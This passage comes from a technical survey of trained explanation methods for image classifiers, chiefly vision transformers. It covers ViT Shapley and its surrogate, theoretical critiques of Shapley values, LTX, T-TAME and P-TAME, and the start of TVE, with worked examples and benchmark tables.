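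They removed random patches and measured how far the prediction moved from the one for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods of hiding them worked well, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. With more patches missing, predictions drifted for all models without further training. Further training on masked images largely corrected this, about equally well with attention masking and with zeroed pixels, so learning to handle incomplete images mattered more than how the patches were hidden.

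This further training produces the surrogate. It starts as a copy of the target model f, and training adjusts its parameters β to minimize

E [ D_KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S; β) ) ],

where g(x_S; β) is the surrogate's prediction from the visible patches. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. If the target model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the full image, and the surrogate gives each 0.5 from a few patches, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

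The surrogate often cannot bring this to zero. Suppose the same patch of grass occurs in two equally common photographs, and the target model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Given only the grass, the surrogate must output the same probability for both, and the best choice is the average, 0.5. In general, the ideal surrogate outputs the target model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches.

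For each training image, Covert and colleagues chose the number of visible patches uniformly at random from 0 to 196, then randomly selected that many patches to show. Images with almost no visible patches are therefore as common as images with about half their patches visible, unlike in the training of EVAL-X.

### Training the explainer

The explainer has one more attention layer than the classifier, followed by three fully connected layers that turn each patch's token into one score per class. For ImageNette, it outputs 196 × 10 scores. Its loss is the one from FastSHAP, with v(S) now the surrogate's probability for class y:

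L(θ) = E [ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ )² ], subject to Σᵢ φᵢ = v(all) − v(∅).

The probability of drawing a set S is proportional to (|S| − 1)! (d − |S| − 1)!, which strongly favours very small and very large sets. With 196 patches, about 8.6% of the draws show a single patch and another 8.6% hide a single patch, while only 0.17% show exactly half of the image. The surrogate's outputs for nearly empty images therefore strongly influence the explainer, although single-patch images made up only about 0.5% of the surrogate's training data. The draws never include the empty or the complete image, which are instead accounted for by the constraint on the sum of the Shapley values.

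To satisfy this constraint, a final step spreads any discrepancy evenly over the patches. If the explainer's raw scores for the cat photograph are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, they add up to 1.1 instead of 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. This reduces the scores' distance from the true values from 0.22 to 0.14. Jethani and colleagues proved for FastSHAP that this correction never moves a map further from the Shapley values.

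Covert and colleagues drew 32 sets per image and paired each set with its complement, which makes the gradients less noisy. Their explainer performed best when they started from the surrogate's weights and trained all layers, reaching a test loss of 4.318, compared with 4.341 for the same kind of network trained from scratch and 4.339 with a frozen backbone. Even so, AutoGnothi, a later method, keeps the backbone frozen to save memory. Training Covert and colleagues' explainer on two graphics cards took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal.

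### What the loss says about the error

Even a perfect explainer would not reach a test loss of zero, so a loss of 4.318 does not by itself mean that the explainer is inaccurate. For example, with the three patches of the cat photograph, the six possible sets are equally likely in training, and the exact Shapley values give the following differences.

| Visible patches | Actual change in probability | Sum of their Shapley values | Difference |
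|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The average squared difference is 0.0067. No other map with the correct sum has a smaller one, because the ear and the whisker add more together than separately, and one number per patch cannot represent that. The loss would reach zero only for a model whose patches contributed independently.

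Covert and colleagues therefore compare an explainer's loss with L*, the loss of the exact values. They proved that the average distance between the predicted and exact maps satisfies

E ‖φ_predicted − φ_exact‖ ≤ √( 2 H_{d−1} ( L(θ) − L* ) ),

where H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). This sum is 1.5 for three patches and about 5.85 for 196. The proof uses the fact that the loss for one image is a quadratic function of the scores, shaped like a bowl with its lowest permitted point at the Shapley values. The bowl curves upwards by a known minimum amount in every direction, so a map with a loss close to the minimum must also lie close to the exact map.

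If the explainer gives the ear and the whisker 0.4 each and the grass 0, its loss is 0.0133, which is 0.0067 above the minimum. The bound is √(2 × 1.5 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.14, and the actual distance, √(0.1² + 0.1²), is also 0.14. They match because, among maps with the correct sum, the loss rises equally steeply in every direction from the minimum. The bound is therefore exact for any single image and becomes loose only when averaging over images with different errors.

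The theorem justifies training without correct answers, but it cannot show that a finished explainer is accurate, because nobody knows L* for a real vision transformer. If L* were 4.3 on the scale of the reported test losses, starting from the surrogate instead of from scratch would have reduced the excess loss by more than half, from 0.041 to 0.018. If L* were 4.0, the reduction would be only 7%. Covert and colleagues therefore use the loss to choose between explainers, which does not require knowing L*, and use other tests to judge the maps.

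### Results on photographs and X-rays

"Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers" compares ViT Shapley with ten other methods on 1,000 ImageNette photographs and on MURA X-rays classified as abnormal. One of the ten, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the prediction backwards through the network by fixed rules. The paper uses the version by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The table shows the strongest competitors for the correct class.

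| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

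The insertion scores on ImageNette hardly distinguish the methods, since even a random order restores the prediction after a few patches. The deletion scores are more informative. On these, ViT Shapley beats the best competitor by 0.088 on ImageNette and 0.230 on MURA, well outside the margins of error. Some of the weaker results depend on implementation. *SmoothGrad* scored 0.942 for deletion on ImageNette when computed on the patch vectors, barely better than random, but 0.779 when computed on pixels, level with LRP.

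Covert and colleagues tested the values of the scores, not just their order, by hiding random sets of patches and correlating the drop in probability with the sum of the hidden patches' scores. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley's correlation was 0.711, close to LRP's 0.705 and attention rollout's 0.704. This test is probably too easy for the correct class. Hiding more patches usually lowers the probability, so any map with only positive scores will show a correlation, even if it highlights the wrong patches.

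The results for other classes support this reading. Hiding patches tends to raise the probability of a class that is not in the photograph, and most of the methods with positive scores had correlations near −0.68. ViT Shapley, which can give negative scores, had a correlation of 0.672, and the next best method had 0.294. ViT Shapley's insertion score for these classes was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE and 0.005 for a random order. This is the clearest advantage of training a separate output for each class, since attention maps are the same for every class and many of the other maps hardly changed between classes.

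Maps for a single class can still be one-sided, like the hospital map that left out "denies". On X-rays that the classifier classified as normal, restoring patches in the order of ViT Shapley's map for "abnormal" gave that class an average probability of 0.580, compared with 0.169 for a random order. The map correctly identified the patches that favour "abnormal", although the classifier predicted "normal" for the whole image.

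Covert and colleagues repeated the tests on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds and with smaller and larger vision transformers. ViT Shapley had the best deletion score each time, although RISE matched its insertion score on the breed dataset. They trained a new explainer for each dataset and model, so these results are not evidence of transfer. Researchers later tested transfer with a pretrained explainer for several tasks.

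### Accuracy and cost

To check ViT Shapley's estimates directly, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on 100 ImageNette images until it converged and used the results as reference values. To match the accuracy ViT Shapley reached in one pass, KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image, or about 40,000 with more efficient sampling. These figures reflect KernelSHAP's slow convergence as much as ViT Shapley's accuracy. The correlation between ViT Shapley's scores and the reference values was nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others.

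The remaining error affects the maps. ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.691, compared with 0.589, with a margin of 0.053, for the converged KernelSHAP values it is meant to predict. This gap was about as large as ViT Shapley's lead over LRP, so better training could still improve the maps considerably without changing the definition of importance.

Once trained, ViT Shapley took 10 milliseconds per image for all ten classes. RISE took 8.2 seconds and LRP 1.6 seconds, while KernelSHAP needed between 30 minutes and 2 hours to converge. Training ViT Shapley took 19 hours, not counting the surrogate, so it starts to save time overall after 10 to 40 images compared with converged KernelSHAP, and after roughly 8,000 compared with RISE. For a handful of images, a sampling method may well be the better choice.

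### The map explains the surrogate

ViT Shapley was trained to predict the surrogate's responses, and the deletion and insertion scores in the table come from the same surrogate. Its competitors did not have this advantage. RISE, for instance, computed its maps by setting patches to zero, but the test hid patches by attention masking in a network trained to handle it. Deletion scores depend heavily on the masking method, so part of ViT Shapley's lead may come from being trained and tested with the same surrogate and masking method.

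Covert and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a separate evaluator, which they trained directly on images with missing patches. Removing the patches that ViT Shapley scored highest again lowered accuracy fastest, which makes it unlikely that the explainer had merely learned the surrogate's peculiarities. However, the evaluator can show only that the patches contain evidence for the class, not that the original classifier used this evidence.

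ViT Shapley did worse than several other methods on a third test, masked retraining. This test hides the highest-scored patches in all training and test images, trains a new classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy, which should be low if the map found all of the important evidence. Covert and colleagues attribute ViT Shapley's result to information leakage, since the new classifier can learn the object's class from the position and shape of the hidden area. The maps were also made for the correct class, so which patches were hidden depended on the label.

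To test this explanation, they retrained the classifier without position vectors, so it had no information about where the visible patches had been. ViT Shapley then caused the fastest drop in accuracy, but only while few patches were hidden. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing the position vectors also removes legitimate information about how the visible patches were arranged.

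None of these tests ran the unmodified target model on incomplete images. Its unreliable predictions for such images are a good reason not to, but without such a test, the surrogate and the target model may rely on different patches. Suppose half of all images show cats, and every cat image contains both an ear and a whisker, while the other images contain neither. The target model uses only the ear. A surrogate that receives only the whisker can still infer that an ear is present, so for a cat image v is 0.5 with no patches and 1 with either patch or both. Each patch then has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the whisker gets half of the credit although the target model does not use it.

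Jethani and colleagues accept this consequence in *FastSHAP*. They write that with a surrogate, the values describe the model's dependence on the *information* in a feature rather than its *algebraic* dependence on the feature. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what evidence in the image supports a prediction, but a poor choice for a developer who suspects a shortcut. Covert and colleagues noticed that their maps often highlighted the sky behind a parachute or the face of a man holding a fish, and concluded that the classifier was prone to such confounders. It may be, but a surrogate could also have learned from the training photographs that sky suggests a parachute. Checking this would require changing the sky in complete photographs and running the original classifier again.

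A classifier trained with random masking from the start needs no surrogate, so the map explains the network that makes the predictions. Covert and colleagues tried this on ImageNette, and ViT Shapley again had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.736 compared with 0.793 for RISE. Correlated patches can still share credit, because this network also learns to infer missing evidence from the visible patches. The approach also does not help with a classifier that someone else has already trained.

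### Can Shapley values answer the user's question?

Even exact Shapley values may not give people the information they want. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that dividing credit in a game does not suit the ways people use the results, and advised against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Later work made this general concern precise with theorems and counterexamples.

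In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including the common form of Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

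The problem arises even in a model with a single feature, such as the brightness of a watermark. Suppose the brightness is 0.5 in the image to be explained and either 0 or 1 in the baseline images. Two models both output 0.6 at a brightness of 0.5 and 0.1 at 0 and 1. As the brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the first model's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the second's falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Completeness requires a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both cases, so the user cannot tell from the score whether a slightly brighter watermark would raise or lower the output.

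Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour, as long as the class of models is rich enough to bend the function elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Formally, any rule that uses only the scores to decide between the two behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both rates are measured on the models for which the rule works worst. Tossing a coin already achieves equality. A simple gradient, by contrast, always succeeds if the change is small enough.

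Results for trained networks might be better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested small networks on eight datasets. They checked whether Shapley values and other methods could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, *SmoothGrad* and the other methods they tried also performed close to random guessing on the three image datasets.

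These results are limited evidence against ViT Shapley. The image experiments concerned small changes to single pixels, whereas a patch's Shapley value summarizes the effect of removing the whole patch. The proof also covers only Shapley values computed by filling in missing features independently of the visible ones. A surrogate estimates the version that accounts for the visible patches. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for that version but leave the proof to future work.

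Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice is harder to dismiss. They recommend deciding on the question first, then querying the model directly. To learn what happens when the cat's ear disappears, for example, one can hide it and see the probability fall by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The Shapley value of 0.5 is a less accurate answer to that question. Direct querying can require many evaluations when the question involves many features. Even under favourable assumptions about how smooth the model is, they needed roughly 20,000 evaluations to find out with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels.

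*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) attributes the problem to scoring each feature separately. It proves that such scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the cat photograph, a score of 0.8 for the ear and whisker together would be exactly right, whereas their separate scores overstate what each contributes alone.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the highest score

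Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a more direct criticism in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. Their main example is a classifier with four binary features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1.

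For the input 0, 0, 0, 0, the output is 0. Fixing the last three features at 0 guarantees this output whatever the first feature is, and no smaller set of features does, so the first feature is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is 0.1719, while each of the others gets −0.1198. The first feature therefore has the largest value in absolute terms, although it is the only one that could not have changed the prediction by itself or in any minimal combination. This happens because Shapley values also average over inputs where the other features are different. The average output is 3/16 across all possible inputs and 3/8 across those where the first feature is 0.

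A map of the evidence for output 0 would show the first feature as negative, because it pushes towards output 1, and the other three as positive. Marques-Silva and Huang do not accept that this difference in sign is enough to separate the features, because the first has no role in either setting or changing this prediction. They also examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 11.65% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger value than a relevant one with the same sign.

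These faults are less common when counted by prediction instead of by function. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for some input in 61.7% of the functions, but in only about 10% of the million or so predictions. An irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in 0.16% of predictions. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with these faults exist for any number of features, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the counterexamples to features with more than two values and to more than two classes. The faults can therefore occur in large functions as well as small ones, but nobody knows how common they are for a vision transformer on photographs.

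The dispute is partly about what counts as relevant. In the four-feature example, the first feature is a switch, since the other three can matter only when it is 0. REAL-X's one-patch explanations were misleading because they left out such a switch. Including the switch may help someone who wants to understand how the classifier works, but it will mislead someone who wants to know what guaranteed this particular output. The example also treats all 16 inputs as equally likely, which is unrealistic for images. Using a surrogate avoids that assumption, but the ignored whisker showed that the problem remains. Bilodeau and colleagues also point to earlier examples in which Shapley values of this kind gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

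The critics have since moderated their conclusion. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the faults come from the current definition of the scores, not from using Shapley values, and proposes a definition that avoids them. FastSHAP's loss works with any function v, so an explainer could in principle learn redefined scores too. The obstacle would be computing v, which requires checking whether some patches guarantee a prediction. That is easy with 16 possible inputs but extremely hard with every possible image.

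## 2023–2024: Explainers trained to keep only what the prediction needs

Two later explainers, LTX and T-TAME, query the frozen target model directly, without the surrogate that ViT Shapley needed. They are also trained for a simpler goal than Shapley values. This goal is sufficiency, which means the map should pick out a small part of the image from which the target model still makes the same prediction. Dabkowski and Gal trained masks for sufficiency in 2017, but they also required that removing the region destroy the prediction. LTX and T-TAME, as tested, drop that requirement.

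### LTX: a copy of the target model that scores patches

Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) introduced LTX in a paper with the same main title as the 2018 L2X paper, *Learning to Explain*. The explainer starts as a copy of the target vision transformer. Unlike the target model, it ignores the class token. It passes each of the 196 patch tokens through a small network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Interpolation then enlarges the 14 by 14 grid of scores to the size of the image.

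The scores act as a mask. For a pixel value x with score m, the target model receives

x_masked = m · x + (1 − m) · z,

where z is a single number that LTX learns together with the explainer. A score of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, a score of 0 replaces it with z, and a score of 0.3 leaves a faint trace of the original. The target model's weights stay fixed, but gradients have to pass through it to reach the explainer. LTX therefore needs more access to the model than RISE does.

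The loss has two parts:

L = −ln p(masked image) + 30 × (mask penalty),

where p is the target model's probability for the class to be explained. The penalty for a score m is −ln(1 − m), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.1 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9. Barkan and colleagues found that simply charging for the average score works about as well.

The cat photograph shows the trade-off in that simpler version. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 from the ear alone and 0.9 from the ear and whisker together. If the penalty for keeping the whole image is 1, the ear and whisker have a loss of 0.11 + 0.67 = 0.77 after rounding, compared with 1.03 for the ear alone and 1.11 for the whole image. If the penalty is 3, the ear alone has the lowest loss, at 1.69 compared with 2.11 for the ear and whisker, even though the probability drops to 0.5. So the map, unlike a set of Shapley values, depends on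 the penalty weight.

LTX trains its explainer in two stages. The explainer first learns from only 1,000 images, one for each ImageNet class. Then, for each image to be explained, LTX continues training on that image alone for up to 25 updates. To explain a class other than the predicted one, LTX needs a new round of this second stage for that class, whereas ViT Shapley outputs maps for all classes at once.

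### Positive and negative perturbation

Two of the four tests in the LTX paper follow Chefer, Gur and Wolf. *Positive perturbation* blackens the image's pixels 10% at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and checks after each step whether the model still predicts the original class. The result is the area under the curve of unchanged predictions, averaged over many images. A low value is good, because the prediction should change early. *Negative perturbation* starts with the lowest-scored pixels instead, so a high value is good because the prediction should change late.

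Deletion and insertion measure the class probability instead of the predicted class. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the deletion score improves, but the positive perturbation score doesn't change as long as "cat" is still the most likely class.

Barkan and colleagues ran all four tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They explained the classes predicted by a Base-size vision transformer (ViT-B) and by ResNet101, a convolutional network.

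| Test | ViT-B: LTX | ViT-B: best competitor | ResNet101: LTX | ResNet101: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive perturbation (lower is better) | 11.19 | 17.03 | 8.65 | 12.31 |
| Negative perturbation (higher is better) | 64.83 | 54.61 | 61.13 | 55.78 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 54.40 | 48.96 | 50.52 | 51.50 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 11.07 | 14.20 | 9.24 | 12.15 |

LTX scores better in seven of the eight comparisons, most by a clear margin. But the four rows are closer to two tests, each scored in two ways. Barkan and colleagues computed insertion by blackening the least important pixels first, as in negative perturbation, and deletion follows the same order as positive perturbation.

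### Choosing the map by its test score

A more serious problem is that Barkan and colleagues chose between versions of the LTX explainer using the same scores they later reported. They monitored positive and negative perturbation scores during training, including the tuning on each test image, and kept the version that scored best, returning to the map from before tuning if tuning brought no improvement. If they checked after every update, the reported map would be the best of up to 26, while each competing method supplied only one. The scores of 11.19 and 64.83 may also come from different maps of the same image, because the best version was selected separately for each test.

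Selecting a map this way requires no human labels when the map explains the predicted class, so anyone using LTX could do it. But a score used to choose a map is no longer an independent check of that map.

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same group, gives an idea of how much selection can achieve. It generates several candidate maps per image and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen test. Each candidate adds up gradients along a path from a randomly drawn "missing" input to the real one. In the version without per-image tuning, changing only the number of candidates, from 4 to 64, lowered positive perturbation on ResNet101 from 15.42 to 11.43 and deletion from 12.12 to 8.47. LTX's leads on these tests with the vision transformer were 5.84 and 3.13, so selection could explain a good part of them. Selection probably helps LTX less than *BEE*, since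 successive versions of one explainer should differ less than randomly drawn candidates.

Insertion is the most reliable of the four results, because Barkan and colleagues chose which version to report by its positive perturbation score, not its insertion score. LTX still leads by 5.44 on the vision transformer, which is decent evidence that the method itself works. On ResNet101, insertion is the only test that LTX loses. Barkan and colleagues suspect this is because the maps for this network are coarse, with only 7 by 7 scores. But Grad-CAM won that test, and its maps for such networks are just as coarse.

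*BEE* defends adapting maps to a test on the grounds that researchers have not agreed on which test is right. Its own experiments show how much the results depend on the test. On ResNet101, paths that start from uniformly random values gave the best deletion score for 51% of images, but the best insertion score for only 26%. This supports the claim that the right test is unsettled more than it supports adapting maps to a test. Someone who wants to understand a prediction needs one map, and *BEE* concedes that practitioners often look for a single explanation that does well on several tests.

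Tuning a map to one score can also make it do badly on others. In *P-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025) tested Opti-CAM, which adjusts its map for each image to maximize the model's confidence on the masked image. On a vision transformer, masking with the complete map lowered confidence by only 0.15% on average. When only the top 15% of pixels remained, confidence fell by 93.36%, the largest drop among the eight methods tested.

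### The cost of tuning each image

Per-image tuning also gives up part of the speed that justified training an explainer. Each update runs both the explainer and the target model forwards and backwards. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, 25 updates are equivalent to 150 forward passes. Checking positive perturbation after every update requires nine blackened images per version, or up to 234 more passes. The total of nearly 400 is far below the 8,000 that RISE needs for a vision transformer, but far above the single pass that an untuned explainer needs. Even a few steps of tuning greatly slow AHA, a 2026 explainer. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.016 seconds per map without tuning and 0.547 seconds with three steps.

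It is unclear how much LTX would lose without this tuning stage. In one example from Barkan and colleagues, the prediction changed after 20% of the pixels were blacked out using the original map, and after 10% using the map from the fourth update. They give no average scores for the untuned explainer and no running times. *BEE* treats tuning as optional and loses little without it. Its positive perturbation score on ViT-B, where lower is better, is 12.17 with tuning and 12.51 without. However, the untuned version still chooses the best of eight candidates, each of which takes ten steps along its path, so its score doesn't show how well LTX would do in a single pass.

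### T-TAME: reading the target model's own features

In *T-TAME*, Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) keep the single pass and use more computation in training instead. They train a small module that takes as input the features the target model computes while classifying the image. They call the module an attention mechanism, but it consists of simple convolutions and does not compare patches through queries and keys.

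For ViT-B-16, the Base-size model with 16 by 16 pixel patches, the module takes the outputs of the last three layers. It discards the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, with 768 numbers at each position. A separate branch transforms each layer's grid. The module joins the three results, giving 2,304 numbers at each position, and a final step turns these into 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, one for each ImageNet class. These steps treat each position separately, so only the target model combines information from different patches. By this description, the module has about four million trained weights, far fewer than a full copy of the target model.

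During training, the map for the predicted class masks the image, and the frozen target model classifies the result. The loss is

L = 1.5 × (−ln p) + 2 × [average of E^0.3 + 0.005 × V],

where p is the probability of the originally predicted class, E stands for the scores in the maps and V measures the squared differences between neighbouring scores. The exponent of 0.3 makes faint scores expensive. A score of 0.01 costs 0.25 and a score of 0.5 costs 0.81, compared with 1 for a full score, so the module does best to leave unneeded patches very close to zero.

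The penalties also apply to maps for randomly chosen other classes, for which an empty map is best. After training, however, T-TAME rescales every map to range from 0 to 1, so a nearly empty map can look as vivid as a full one. Ntrougkas and colleagues show a map for "banana" on a photograph of a spoonbill, although the vision transformer gave that class almost no probability. A reader would need to see the class probability next to such a map.

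T-TAME has no surrogate, so how it fills hidden areas matters. For vision transformers, it subtracts the dataset's average colour before applying the mask, so a fully hidden area takes on that colour. For convolutional networks, it applies the mask first, which leaves hidden areas black. Ntrougkas and colleagues swapped the two procedures and measured the *average drop*, the percentage by which the model's confidence falls when the image is masked with the map. With half of the pixels kept, the swap raised the average drop only from 23.64% to 25.49% for the vision transformer, but from 27.88% to 73.56% for the convolutional ResNet-50. This somewhat supports querying a vision transformer without a surrogate, though the test compares only two kinds of filling.

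### How well T-TAME does in one pass

Ntrougkas and colleagues tested T-TAME on 2,000 ImageNet images. They measured the average drop and two scores from ROAD, a testing framework that removes either the most or the least relevant pixels first and records the model's confidence. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy estimates that make the outline of the removed area hard to see, so the outline is less likely to reveal the class. The table shows the results for ViT-B-16. LRP in the table is the version by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

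| Test | T-TAME | RISE | Grad-CAM | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, complete map (lower is better) | 8.19% | 13.52% | 37.19% | 67.07% |
| Average drop, top 50% of pixels (lower is better) | 23.64% | 31.94% | 40.74% | 63.19% |
| Average drop, top 15% of pixels (lower is better) | 72.89% | 79.56% | 73.11% | 88.68% |
| ROAD, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | 26.48% | 38.77% | 29.29% | 29.28% |
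| ROAD, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | 81.60% | 82.81% | 78.49% | 81.52% |
| Forward passes per map | 1 | 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

The first row overstates T-TAME's advantage because average drop favors maps that highlight large areas, and T-TAME's maps tend to highlight larger areas than those of its competitors. A map that scores every pixel 1 hides nothing and so has a perfect average drop of 0%. With only the top 15% of pixels, T-TAME's lead over Grad-CAM nearly disappears. T-TAME's loss also trains it to minimize something close to the average drop. On the ROAD scores, which were not used in its training, T-TAME is slightly better than LRP at finding the most relevant pixels and practically level with it on the least relevant ones. These results suggest that one pass of T-TAME can match or beat much slower methods, but not by the margins in the first two rows.

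T-TAME's selection procedure is cleaner than LTX's because Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the training settings on 2,000 separate images, partly by the average drop at 15%, and did not adapt the explainer to individual test images. They do not compare T-TAME with LTX, and the two papers share no test score, so we can't tell from them which method makes better maps. T-TAME learns from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, while LTX learns from only 1,000. Using three layers seems to matter little for the vision transformer. With only the last layer, the average drop at 15% was 72.97%, almost the same as with all three.

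T-TAME's module has to fit the target model's internal features. *P-TAME* avoids this by taking features from a separate convolutional classifier, ResNet-18, whose weights also stay frozen. On ViT-B-16, it improved the average drop at 15% to 62.69%. But it did worse than T-TAME at finding the most relevant pixels in the paper's own version of the ROAD test, where 33.89% of predictions stayed unchanged, against 24.66% for T-TAME. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this to P-TAME's finer maps, which have 3,136 scores to rank instead of 196.

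P-TAME's training procedure works with any image classifier, but each target model needs its own trained module. The separate classifier should also be trained on the target's data. When Ntrougkas and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained only on the ten classes of ImageNette to explain a ResNet-50, the average drop at 15% rose from 77.53% to 84.27%.

### Evidence that a sufficient mask leaves out

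Both LTX and T-TAME can miss evidence that the model uses as a backup. Suppose a different cat classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 whenever the ear, the whisker or both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Keeping the ear alone is enough, so adding the whisker only makes the mask larger. The fourth column of the table shows the loss when the size penalty for keeping the whole image is 1. The last column adds a penalty if the hidden part still supports the prediction.

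| Patches kept | Probability from these patches | Probability from the rest | Loss for sufficiency | Loss with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.74 |
| Ear and whisker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The sufficient map would highlight only one of the two patches, whereas Shapley values would give each 0.4. A user who covered the highlighted ear would be surprised that the prediction did not change.

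Insertion cannot detect the omission, because the probability is already 0.9 after the first patch. Deletion can detect it, because if the map scores the whisker as low as the grass and the grass happens to be removed first, the average probability is 0.63 instead of the 0.37 that a complete map achieves. LTX's good deletion score suggests that its maps often rank the backup evidence highly. This may be due to the selection by positive perturbation, which rewards such rankings, rather than to LTX's loss.

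Such redundancy is common in real photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) proposed searching for different small sets of patches that each preserve the model's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) applied this kind of search to 5,000 ImageNet images and found more than one sufficient region in about 30% of them. Each region had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, and two regions could share at most one of the image's 49 patches. The classifiers were convolutional, and the figure could well be higher for transformers, since Ntrougkas and colleagues note that vision transformers draw on separate regions of an image and stay accurate when parts are missing. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) links the use of more separate pieces of evidence to higher accuracy, so the omission would be more of a problem for better models.

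*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos et al., 2023) took the sufficiency goal further than LTX. Its explainer uses the hidden layers of a vision transformer to look for the fewest patches that keep all class probabilities nearly unchanged. In one test, a transformer counted the red squares in a grid of nine. The answer can be found from the red squares alone, or from the other squares alone by subtracting their number from nine. A map of either set passes as faithful, so sufficiency alone cannot show which squares the model counted.

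On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, VISION DIFFMASK did best on negative perturbation, with 21.8 against 17.8 for attention rollout. On positive perturbation, where lower is better, it scored 12.9, worse than the 9.8 of the method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to their maps, which sharply separate relevant patches from irrelevant ones but hardly rank the relevant ones. For example, a whole airplane gets a high score, so the test may start by removing an unimportant piece of it.

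The obvious remedy is the added penalty in the table, which makes keeping both patches the better choice. Barkan and colleagues include such a term in their general formula for LTX but leave testing it to future work. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) treats sufficiency and necessity as separate properties and calls an explanation complete if it has both. A complete explanation must also cover the backup evidence, so it can be much larger than the smallest sufficient region, as in Dabkowski and Gal's photograph of seals.

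## 2023–2024: A pretrained explainer for several image tasks

ViT Shapley and T-TAME learn a separate output for each class of the target model, and LTX learns from the target model's own predictions. A hospital that adapts one backbone to ten tasks would therefore have to train ten explainers, even if the classifiers differed only in their last layer. In *TVE*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) proposed pretraining one explainer for the backbone, the Transferable Vision Explainer, and reusing it for every task. An earlier version of the paper, *LETA* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023), presented the same method under another name.

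### Predicting features instead of scores

TVE treats the target model as two parts, f(x) = H(G(x)). The backbone G turns an image into a feature vector, and the task's classifier H turns that vector into class probabilities. In most of the tests, H is a single linear layer and the only part that changes from task to task.

For each patch z, TVE considers a neighbourhood N(z), which is either the patch alone or the patch with others one or two steps away. The explainer predicts two feature vectors for it:

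g = G(image with only N(z) visible), h = G(image with everything except N(z) visible).

Wang and colleagues call the collection of these vectors the *meta-attribution*. For a Base-size vision transformer, each vector has 768 numbers, so the explainer outputs 196 × 2 × 768 = 301,056 numbers per image. ViT Shapley outputs 1,960 for a task with ten classes.

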